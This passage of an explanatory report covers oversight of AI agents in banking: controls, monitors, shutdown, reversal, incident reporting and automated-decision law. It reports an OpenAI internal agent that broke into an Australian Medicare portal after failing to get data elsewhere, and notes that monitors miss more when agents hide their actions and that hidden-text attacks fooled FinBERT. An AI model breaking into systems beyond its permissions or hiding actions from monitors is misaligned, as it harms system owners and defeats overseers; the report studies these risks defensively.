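Many of these controls would work for the dispute agent with little change, because a payment system can count money and requests as easily as an exchange connection can.

| Control in trading | Equivalent for the dispute agent | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | £100 limit for each claim | Well |
| Capital limit for the whole firm | Hourly and daily limits on total refunds | Well |
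| Check for duplicate orders | One refund for each payment | Well |
| Throttle on repeated executions | Limit on card blocks per hour | Well, if the bank knows the usual number |
| Kill function | Payment and card systems reject all the agent's requests | Well for future actions, but not for finished ones |
| Limit on distance from the market price | None | Poorly |

The last control is hard to replace because a refund has no market price to check it against. A program can reject an order to buy a $20 share for $50 from the price alone. But a payment system can't distinguish a £60 refund to an honest customer from one to a dishonest customer. To tell them apart, the bank has to find out what happened between the customer and the shop.

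Money limits are even less useful for blocked cards and frozen accounts. If the agent wrongly froze 1,000 accounts, it would pay out nothing and stay within every refund limit. The bank can limit the number of blocks and freezes instead. If the agent usually blocks 40 cards an hour, the card system might suspend its permission to block cards after 80 in an hour and alert an employee. The limit would also delay valid blocks during a wave of fraud, so somebody would have to be available at all hours to lift it.

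Knight could calculate its loss by selling the shares, but a bank has no equivalent way to measure the harm to a customer left without a working card for a weekend.

### How many cases a random check needs

Without a price to compare actions with, a bank has to look for mistakes in the cases themselves. The simplest method is to check some at random. If a fault affects a share *p* of actions, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one affected case is:

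1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects 0.1% of actions, a bank must check about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that is affected. At the dispute agent's usual volume, such a fault would harm 20 customers a day. A bank that checked 200 cases a day would need 15 days to check 3,000, and the fault would harm about 300 customers in that time. Checking all 3,000 in a single day, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours of work.

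That calculation optimistically assumes that reviewers recognise every mistake they see. If they recognised only half, they would need to review about 6,000 cases. They would also have to notice that the fault was new. At the agent's ordinary error rate of 2%, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 familiar mistakes and only about three from the new fault.

Random checks are still worth doing because they give the bank an unbiased estimate of its overall error rate, which it needs to judge its other methods. But they find rare faults too slowly to be the only defence against them.

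### Threshold alarms

An alarm on a total or a pattern can detect a problem much faster than random checks. Suppose the agent normally refunds 60% of disputes from the retailer that accounts for 100 a day, and an update makes it refund all of them. Random checks would seldom reveal this, because a single refund would not look odd.

An alarm could instead count consecutive refunds for each retailer. If claims were independent, the chance of any given 25 consecutive claims all ending in refunds would be about three in a million (0.6²⁵). An alarm set at 25 would therefore sound after about six hours, when the fault had affected 25 claims, and false alarms would be rare.

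The alarm works because someone chose to count refunds by retailer. It would miss a fault that affected 20 unrelated customers a day, or one that made the agent refund the wrong claims without changing the total. It would also miss a fault present since the agent's launch, because the bank would have treated the faulty rate as normal.

Each alarm a bank adds produces some false warnings. Staff who receive hundreds of messages a day may fail to act on them, as Knight's employees failed to act on the 97 emails. Each alarm therefore needs a named person who must respond to it. For the most serious faults, it also needs to trigger an automatic pause that takes effect even if that person doesn't respond.

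### AI monitors and the mistakes they share

A monitor is a program that checks an AI agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Some monitors only apply simple rules, but an AI monitor can also read the customer's letter, the shop's reply and the agent's tool calls. Its main advantage is that it can do this for all 20,000 cases, and before each refund goes out if the bank accepts a delay of a few seconds.

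If a monitor flagged 80% of the agent's wrong decisions and 1% of its right ones, it would flag 320 of the 400 mistakes made each day, along with 196 correct decisions. Employees could check all 516 in about 43 hours and, if they judged every one correctly, would fix 320 mistakes. The 14 reviewers who check the largest claims, the least certain claims and a random sample fix about 220 in 110 hours.

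| Method | When it would find a fault that affects 20 unrelated customers a day | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 200 cases a day | 15 days for a 95% chance of including one case | Rare faults, until they have affected many people |
| Threshold alarm | Probably never | Faults that do not change anything the bank counts |
| AI monitor that flags 80% of mistakes | The first day, with about 16 of the 20 cases flagged | Mistakes that it shares with the agent |

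A monitor that runs on the same model as the agent may make the same mistakes, as may a second agent that approves refunds. If the monitor shared three quarters of the agent's 400 mistakes, it could catch at most 100 of them. A high rate of agreement between the two would then look like evidence that both were working well.

Attackers can exploit the same weakness. Ren and colleagues describe a test that altered financial headlines with hidden text and lookalike characters. One method fooled FinBERT, a language model for financial text, 67% of the time, and the other 99%. A monitor that used the same model to read the same headline would probably be fooled too. A customer's letter that deceives the dispute agent could also deceive a monitor that reads it.

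Using a different model for the monitor helps, but models from different companies learn from much of the same text and can still share mistakes. It is safer to give the monitor different evidence as well. Ren and colleagues propose that each stage of an agent's work have at least one source of evidence the agent does not control. For a disputed purchase, the monitor could get the delivery record directly from the courier instead of relying on the order the agent retrieved.

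In published tests, many of them on coding and computer tasks, AI monitors catch a lot of harmful behaviour but can miss a substantial share. They generally miss more when an agent hides what it is doing or when operators set them to raise few false alarms. Results vary so much between tasks that a bank cannot assume a vendor's figure will hold for its own disputes.

The bank can measure its monitor's miss rate with seeded errors, as it does for reviewers, but it should also test the monitor on the agent's own past mistakes. People tend to invent errors that are obvious to people, so a monitor might catch nearly all of them and still miss the cases that confused the agent.

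### Stopping without making things worse

The mechanism for stopping an agent, like the agent's permissions, should work outside the agent. For example, the payment system can reject every request from the agent's account. This also applies to an agent rented from a vendor. A bank that has to telephone the vendor to ask for a shutdown does not meet the standard that ESMA describes for trading firms.

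Staff should also stop the system before they diagnose the fault. Knight's engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading, and their attempted repair spread the fault to seven more servers. The bank can avoid this by deciding in advance which events justify a stop and who can order one without permission. That person needs to know nobody will blame them for a reasonable false alarm.

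Pausing refunds unnecessarily does little harm. If the bank paused them for an hour, about 830 customers would wait slightly longer. Pausing card blocks could do far more harm, so the bank might stop refunds at the first serious warning but let the agent keep blocking cards, unless the blocks themselves were going wrong. To do this, the bank needs separate switches for refunds and card blocks.

The bank also has to choose whether to let the agent finish its current cases and take no new ones, or to reject every request immediately. Letting it finish is better if the problem is a growing number of slow replies, while an immediate stop is better if a fraudster has found a way to control the agent. Since the dispute agent takes a few seconds over each case and starts about 14 a minute, an immediate stop would probably leave only one or two cases unfinished. But if refunds wait in a queue before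 the bank pays them, it has to stop that queue too.

Unfinished cases can cause new mistakes when the agent restarts. If the agent ordered a replacement card just before it was stopped but never received confirmation, it may order another. Engineers prevent this by attaching a unique reference to each request, so that the receiving system carries out the request only once, even if it arrives several times. They call such a request idempotent.

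Other programs may keep running after the agent has stopped. For example, the old rule that blocks any card labelled "probable fraud" would still block cards labelled that morning. The stop procedure should cover such programs too.

### Who does the work while the agent is off?

If the bank turns its agent off, it still receives 20,000 disputes a day. Its 14 reviewers, settling 40 each, would get through 560, or about 3%. The bank would need another 486 clerks to settle the rest the same day, and if it has dismissed them, it cannot quickly hire and train replacements. Managers will know this during an incident, and it will make them reluctant to turn the agent off.

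A fallback therefore has to reduce the work as well as provide people to do it. Staff could start with claims close to a legal deadline and customers who have no working card. The bank could pay the smallest claims under a fixed rule. It could also borrow trained employees from other departments, as long as they practise often enough to remember how to handle disputes.

Returning to the agent's previous version needs no extra staff. It is a good choice if the fault began with a recent change and the bank has kept the old version in working order. However, the old version may no longer work if other systems have changed since it was last used. Knight's experience is a reason to test it on a few cases before returning it to full use.

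RTS 6 requires trading firms to plan for the loss of systems, staff and outside suppliers, and to test those plans every year. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A bank could run a similar test by switching off its agent for two hours, which would leave staff with about 1,700 disputes to handle. The test would show whether the shutdown works, how quickly the backlog grows and whether the employees named in the plan still work at the bank.

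### Reversing a finished action

An action is easiest to reverse before it has taken full effect, which is the argument for holding refunds before payment. A delay helps only if the firm has a right to cancel during it. In 2012, American brokers generally had up to three business days to settle share trades under the Code of Federal Regulations, but Knight still had to honour most of its trades.

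Once an action is final, a firm usually has to offset it with a new action, called a compensating transaction, while the original stays in the records. Knight sold the shares it had not meant to buy and bought back those it had not meant to sell, and it lost the difference in price. To offset a mistaken £60 refund, the bank would take £60 back from the customer's account. If she has spent the money, this could push her into debt because of the bank's mistake, so the bank may do better to absorb the loss.

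The bank has to correct the "probable fraud" label on the customer's file first, then any decisions that depended on it, and then unblock her card. If an employee unblocks the card but leaves the label, the old rule will block it again. The bank may also owe her compensation for the missed train.

A bulk reversal is also an automated action and can go wrong in the same way as the original. If a program took £60 back from each of the roughly 200 customers affected by the missing zeros, it would also take money from those who were owed it. The extra work of having employees check each claim first is small compared with the harm of a second incident.

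To find those 200 people, the bank has to search its records for the cause instead of waiting for complaints. Many customers who receive an undeserved refund will never complain, and someone whose valid claim the agent refused may assume the bank was right. Ren and colleagues treat finding every later decision affected by a corrupted input as an open research question, so a bank should expect its first list to be incomplete.

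Some of the people affected will not be customers. The shop may have lost the £60 that the bank refunded. In Knight's case, 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while the firm accounted for over half of the trading in them, and other investors bought and sold at those distorted prices. Some gained and some lost, and Knight could not reverse the effects for all of them.

### How quickly a firm must report an incident

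People affected by a harmful action can protect themselves only if somebody tells them about it. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, sets deadlines for reporting major technology incidents to the authorities.

| Report | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Initial notification | Within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
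| Intermediate report | Within 72 hours of the initial notification |
| Final report | Within one month of the latest intermediate report |

If a European bank discovered at nine on Monday morning that an intruder had taken control of its agent, and classified the incident as major at noon, its first report under DORA would be due by four that afternoon. The bank would not need to know the cause by then, because the staged deadlines let a firm give early notice and correct the details later. DORA also requires a firm to tell clients without undue delay when a major incident affects their financial interests.

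These deadlines would not apply to many of an agent's mistakes. A firm decides whether an incident is major using measures such as the number of clients affected, the length of the disruption and the cost. About 200 doubtful refunds worth £12,000 would probably not qualify. DORA also defines incidents by damage to the security of a firm's systems, which an agent may not cause when it makes bad decisions within its permissions. A bank therefore needs its own rule for when to tell customers about smaller or less obvious failures.

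### The Medicare portal breach

A breach by one of OpenAI's own agents in June 2026 is an example of late notice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another body, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

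OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. It found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
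| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia sees the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and then about four more weeks to report it. It found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to Information Age and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). That broad search was better than Knight's narrow response to its 2011 loss, but a monitor that could recognise an intrusion might have alerted OpenAI in June.

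OpenAI chose the later delay. Bot Mutiny reports that the company meant to give agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access and its own response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026).

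DORA did not apply, because OpenAI is not a European financial firm. A 24-hour deadline like DORA's would have required a first notice by 13 August, four weeks before the email. It would not have affected the 54 days before that, because the deadline runs only from when a firm becomes aware of an incident. A reporting deadline can give a firm a reason not to look too hard for incidents, unless the law also requires it to monitor its systems.

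The notice then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia checked once a day. Staff saw it almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing, but Bot Mutiny reports that the agency first contacted the company for details on 22 September, 12 days after the email. RTS 6 requires algorithmic trading firms to ensure that regulators and exchanges can always reach the staff who monitor trading, and to test those contacts periodically, including outside trading hours.

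## What is a person owed when a system decides about them?

Incident reports help only after a firm recognises that something went wrong. A lender that refuses a loan usually believes its system worked, so the applicant has to find any mistake herself, using whatever information and rights the law gives her.

Suppose a woman applies online for an €8,000 loan to replace her car. A credit agency gives her a low score because her file includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to someone with the same name, and the lender's system refuses her within seconds. She first needs to know that the lender has refused her and that a machine made the decision. She also needs the reasons, or she won't find out about the phone bill. She can then ask the agency to correct her file and, once it has, ask a person at the lender to reconsider. A reviewer who rereads the uncorrected file will probably refuse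 her again. Correcting the file doesn't reopen her application unless the lender agrees to look at it again.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

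The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article, although worded as a right, works as a prohibition, so it applies even if nobody objects. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The applicant's lender would probably rely on the contract. It would then have to let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the refusal. Under Article 15 she can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", and under Article 16 she can have inaccurate data corrected.

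A loan applicant can have her data corrected whether a person or a system refused her, but the special protections for automated decisions apply only when the decision was "solely" automated. A lender might try to avoid them by having a clerk click "refuse" whenever a score is low. A credit agency might argue that it only supplies the score and does not decide who gets a loan.

### When a score is already a decision

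In the case lawyers usually call SCHUFA, after the German credit agency, a lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ. She asked the agency to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and argued that its clients made the actual decisions.

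The Court rejected this and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

The Court was concerned that a person could be left without an explanation. If the lender alone had made a decision, the agency would not have had to explain its scoring. The lender would have owed an explanation but generally couldn't have given one, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

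After SCHUFA, a firm has to look at how its system's output is used to tell whether the system recommends or decides. Imagine two lenders that buy the same score from a credit agency. One refuses 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants. The other asks for payslips, considers them, and refuses 60. The score is very likely a decision about the first lender's applicants and probably only advice about the second's. The agency may have to ask its clients how they use its scores before it knows its own legal duties. The Court didn't say what refusal rate makes a score a decision, so lenders between these two can't be sure whether theirs is one.

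The accuracy of the score makes no difference to this test. Even if all 98 refusals were sound, the applicants would still have the rights that come with an automated decision. This is sensible, because people rely partly on those rights to discover unsound refusals.

The reasoning in the SCHUFA case also seems to apply to the dispute agent's "probable fraud" label, which causes an older program to block the card. That case involved separate companies, but a bank that owns both programs has an even weaker argument that the label only informs the decision.

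### What an explanation has to contain

Another refusal, over a much smaller sum, led the Court to say what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her not creditworthy. The agency later gave her information that showed her credit standing as very good. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but this did not explain the refusal.

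In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU Court of Justice held that a woman assessed by a credit agency had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. An expert for the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor and a list of scores covering a year. A firm must explain its system even if it is complex, but the Court held that supplying a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

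The Court suggested that the Vienna judges could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data. The car buyer's lender could tell her that she scored 560, that it requires 600, and that she would have scored 640 without the phone bill. She would then know what to dispute and whether correcting it would change the decision.

Explanations of this kind can also mislead, because the firm chooses which change to describe. It could tell her that she would have passed if she had been ten years older or had asked for €5,000. Both statements could be true, but neither would lead her to the bill. A firm should therefore describe the changes that mattered most, including any that suggest its data could be wrong.

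If an agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

The "actually applied" standard is hard to meet for a lender that uses a language model, because the model's explanation of a refusal is weak evidence of what caused it. If the lender has stored the inputs, it can test that explanation by running the application repeatedly with and without the phone bill.

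### Britain, the United States and the AI Act

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (2026), the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A firm may now fully automate most decisions that significantly affect people. It must tell people about those decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

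For a loan applicant the difference may be small, because lenders could already rely on the contract and owed her similar safeguards. The difference matters more for a credit agency, which has no contract with her. Under SCHUFA, an EU agency needs her consent or a law that authorises its scoring, while a British agency can usually score her without either if it has another lawful basis for using her data. British courts don't have to follow SCHUFA, which was decided after Britain left the EU. But under the Act, anyone judging whether a person was meaningfully involved must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which could lead to a similar result.

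In America, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a creditor to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must be the factors the creditor actually considered or scored, even if their connection with repayment is unclear. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade body America's Credit Unions, points out that the creditor can't just say she failed to reach a qualifying score.

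The creditor doesn't have to explain to the car buyer how or why a factor counted against her. "Length of residence" is an acceptable reason, although it leaves her to guess whether the creditor thought she had moved too recently. "Delinquent credit obligations" would help her much more, because she knows she has none and could dispute the entry with the credit agency under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

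The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for refusing a loan, whether a person or a machine made the decision, so a lender can't avoid this duty by having a clerk issue the refusal. But the Act doesn't give the applicant a right to have a person reconsider the decision.

The American position is stronger than two recent changes make it look. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew two circulars about reasons for decisions by complex algorithms, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. The NCLC (2025), a consumer law centre, notes that the withdrawals left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged. The Bureau then revised Regulation B itself, with effect from 21 July 2026. According to its summary of the rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the amendments concern discriminatory effects, discouragement of applicants and special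 credit programmes, so the notice requirements remain.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would fill a gap in the GDPR for decisions in which a person takes part. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on output from most listed high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

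It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a credit system as high-risk are in the delayed sections, so a lender can argue that no system counts as high-risk before 2 December 2027. An applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before then.

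| Rules | Which decisions they cover | What the person can learn | Can they demand human review? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied | Yes, if the decision rests on contract or consent; otherwise the authorising law must provide it | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Solely automated, with significant effects | Information about the decision | Yes | Fully in force since 5 February 2026 |
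| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Refusals of credit by a person or machine | The principal reasons | No | In force, as revised on 21 July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on most listed high-risk systems, even if a person decides | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Disputable until 2 December 2027 |

### When human involvement counts in law

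Since British and EU firms can avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a person, regulators have had to define what that person must do. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), does so in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer must have the authority and discretion to change the decision, and enough training to understand the system's logic and limitations. They must take into account the data and factors behind the system's output, and act before the firm applies the decision. The ICO closed its consultation on the draft in May, and a statutory code of practice is to follow.

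These conditions apply to each decision, so if a bank checks 200 of the dispute agent's 20,000 daily cases at random, the other 19,800 remain solely automated. The ICO gives freezing a bank account over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant. Blocking a card could also be significant for a customer who has no other way to pay. The draft tells a bank to apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can reliably identify such customers in advance.

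A reviewer with full authority may still not consider the case. The ICO examined recruitment for *Meaningful human involvement*, and most employers told it that their tools only supported hiring managers' decisions. But the ICO often found evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates' scores or answers. In its case study, a manager studies the candidates the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

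A lender could easily fall into the same pattern, because a bad loan costs it money while a wrongly refused applicant usually goes away. If an officer spends ten minutes on each approval but signs off 300 refusals in an hour, each refused applicant gets 12 seconds, which is too little time to notice that a phone bill shows a different date of birth.

When a refused applicant asks for human intervention, European guidelines that the ICO quotes call for a reviewer who has the "authority and capability to change the decision" and who thoroughly assesses all the relevant data and anything the applicant has added. A reviewer who only confirms that the system calculated the score correctly doesn't meet this standard.

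The legal test concerns how people review decisions rather than how many mistakes they find. Experiments on reviewers suggest that an officer could meet every condition and still miss the wrong bill. If an attentive officer makes the mistake, the decision is no longer solely automated, so the applicant loses the special right to contest it that she would have had if a machine alone had made the same error. The American duty to give reasons avoids this problem, and Article 86 would partly correct it in the EU.

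### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions about welfare debts and left people to prove them wrong. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to claim back payments from people whose tax records seemed to show more income than they had reported. The *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The scheme divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

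Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half, when he correctly reported no income. Dividing his annual income of A$26,000 by 26 gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing. Averaging is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work.

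For years before Robodebt, officials had compared tax and welfare records, and staff treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether someone owed money, and they reviewed about 20,000 cases a year. Robodebt removed most of that work, and by late 2016 the department was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

The letters asked recipients to explain the difference. Those who didn't reply, or couldn't produce payslips that might be several years old, could be issued a debt based on the average. The department had the legal power to get the evidence from employers, but it put the burden of proof on recipients, who often couldn't get that evidence themselves. It added a 10% recovery fee to many debts and passed some to private collectors.

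The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. Refunds could return the money, but two mothers told the Royal Commission that their sons had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

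Robodebt used a rule that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, not machine learning. It is still relevant to modern AI systems that take actions because the harm came from the power officials gave the rule and from the checks they removed.

Robodebt also shows a weakness in laws that depend on the type of technology. The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules people have written, so Article 86 would probably not cover a scheme like Robodebt. The ICO's draft similarly excludes simply applying "a rule that a human has already set", such as which payment cards a shop accepts. Averaging does more than apply a rule, because it estimates a person's income from their data. The ICO also treats an automated assessment of benefits based on profiling as a significant decision. But a department that wanted to avoid the safeguards could still argue that its system only applied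 a rule.

### Can individual appeals reveal a fault that affects thousands?

Robodebt's victims could appeal, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal the ruling to a higher authority. The tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other recipients had no easy way to learn of the ruling. The department went on using averages to claim debts from other people for more than two and a half years.

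The main objection to relying on individual rights is that an appeal covers only one decision, and a firm can correct that decision without fixing the fault that caused it. Most people don't appeal, particularly if they need to find another loan quickly. Some faults are also invisible in a single case. An applicant can't tell from her own refusal that the system rejects people like her twice as often as others who are equally likely to repay.

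American credit law used to cover such patterns through Regulation B's "effects test", under which a practice with an unjustified discriminatory effect could be illegal even if the lender hadn't intended to discriminate. The 2026 revision removed that test. Housing groups and two firms that work on fair lending are challenging the change in court, but they did not ask for a preliminary injunction, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. In the meantime, Regulation B prohibits only intentional discrimination, which is hard to prove when a model has found the pattern by itself.

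Defenders of individual rights can reply that appeals reveal widespread faults if somebody pools them. Suppose a large lender receives 900 appeals a month, shares them among 30 employees and upholds 225. A matching error then attaches other people's unpaid bills to 2,000 applicants, and 60 of them appeal. Each employee gets only two more appeals than usual. All 60 succeed, which raises the total upheld to 285, and a manager might put that down to a busy month. But if employees record why each appeal succeeded, the number involving somebody else's debt rises from perhaps five to 65.

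The lender still has to find the fault and reopen the cases of the 1,940 applicants who never appealed. Tribunals can help by publishing their decisions. The Royal Commission recommended this for first-level social security decisions with wider legal or policy implications.

Pooling seems worth doing, because it takes little effort and uses work that the lender has to do anyway. But people who appeal are more likely than those who don't to have the time, documents and confidence to argue, so a fault that mostly affects people who struggle with official letters may produce hardly any appeals. A lender should therefore also check a random sample of its refusals and compare refusal rates between groups, even where the law no longer requires it to justify any difference.

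## Who answers when a vendor owns the model or a customer brings the agent?

The lender whose system attached other people's bills to 2,000 applicants may have rented that system from a vendor. Applicants would still complain to the lender, and financial supervisors would expect the lender to answer them, because a firm remains responsible for work it delegates. The EU's DORA applies this rule to financial firms that use outside technology, and American bank regulators took the same position in their 2023 guidance on third parties. At a conference described in GFTN's *The Governance of Agentic AI and Frontier Models in Financial Services* (2026), Ian Phoenix, a director at Britain's FCA, said that a firm's board and senior management remain accountable however much autonomy they give an agent, and that this accountability does not pass to the model's developer. An official from Singapore's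 MAS took the same view.

The rule is fair to customers, who didn't choose the vendor and usually have no contract with it. But it is easier to apply to suppliers whose work a bank can inspect. If a company prints a bank's statements, the bank can visit the plant and read a statement before it goes out. A rented language model runs on the vendor's computers, where the bank can't examine it and the vendor can replace it overnight. Even the vendor may not be able to explain the model's outputs. In an example in the FSB's June draft, an insurer's vendor admits it doesn't fully understand how its model arrives at a given output.

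### Can a company blame its chatbot?

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its own software in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot on the airline's website told him he could buy a ticket and then claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website that ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot.

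The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts. The chatbot also only gave information, and Moffatt then acted on it. The case for holding a company responsible seems stronger when its agent makes the payment itself.

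A vendor can also become liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California ruled in July 2024 that job applicants could sue Workday, which sells hiring software, as a legal agent of the employers that use the software. In May 2025 the court provisionally let older applicants bring a collective claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, and neither released the employers from their own duties.

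### The Senior Managers regime

British law also makes named individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. She must take reasonable steps to control her part of the business effectively and to oversee what she delegates. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can fine or ban her, but only if it proves that she did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position.

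For the dispute agent, this person is probably the chief operating officer, to whom the head of card disputes reports. The regime requires her to delegate to "an appropriate person", and an agent does not qualify. In practice she delegates to the head of disputes and has to satisfy herself that he can control the agent.

Regulators can hold an executive personally responsible for how a firm oversees its supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed the supplier adequately. Among other failings, he had relied on the supplier's assurance that it was ready without challenging it enough.

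### An update that nobody announced

Suppose the vendor replaces the dispute agent's model one night without telling the bank, and the error rate rises from 2% to 4%. Each day, the agent now gets 800 cases wrong instead of 400, and about £24,000 more goes to the wrong party. The chief operating officer had no way of knowing about the update in advance, but she could have learned from the contract that the vendor was allowed to make one.

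How soon she finds out depends on what she has already set up. If the bank reruns 2,000 old cases every night, the number of mistakes jumps from about 40 to about 80, which is far too large a change to be chance. She would know within a day, after at most 400 extra wrong decisions. If the bank relies on its random sample of 200 cases a day, it would find about 24 mistakes in three days instead of the usual 12. Chance alone would produce that many in only about one three-day period in 700, so she would have good evidence after about 1,200 extra wrong decisions. If she waited for complaints, she might not find out for a month, after 12,000 extra wrong decisions.

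A regulator would find it hard to fault a manager who had arranged the nightly test and given someone authority to stop the agent, even though customers suffered. A manager who had only the vendor's promise of stable performance would be closer to Abarca's position. It is harder to judge a manager who asked for a fixed version of the model, was refused and launched the agent anyway. Her decision could still be reasonable if she recorded her reasons and added other controls. The FSB draft suggests extra testing, stricter approval for certain actions, or starting with low-risk uses. If no control reduces the risk enough, it says a firm may decide not to use the model.

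She would be in the most trouble if the test had shown a problem and she had left the agent running because nobody was available to do its work.

These are judgements about an invented case. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Personal liability gives a manager with a budget a strong reason to pay for the nightly test, though it may also lead some managers to commission reports mainly to protect themselves.

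### What vendors will agree to

A bank can ask its vendor for terms that would make such an update less likely or easier to detect. Large vendors' published terms and documentation from 2025 show that they granted some of these more readily than others.

| Remedy | What large vendors offered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model version | OpenAI and Anthropic let customers choose a dated version | The vendor eventually retires it |
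| Notice of changes | Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model | Changes to the systems that run the model |
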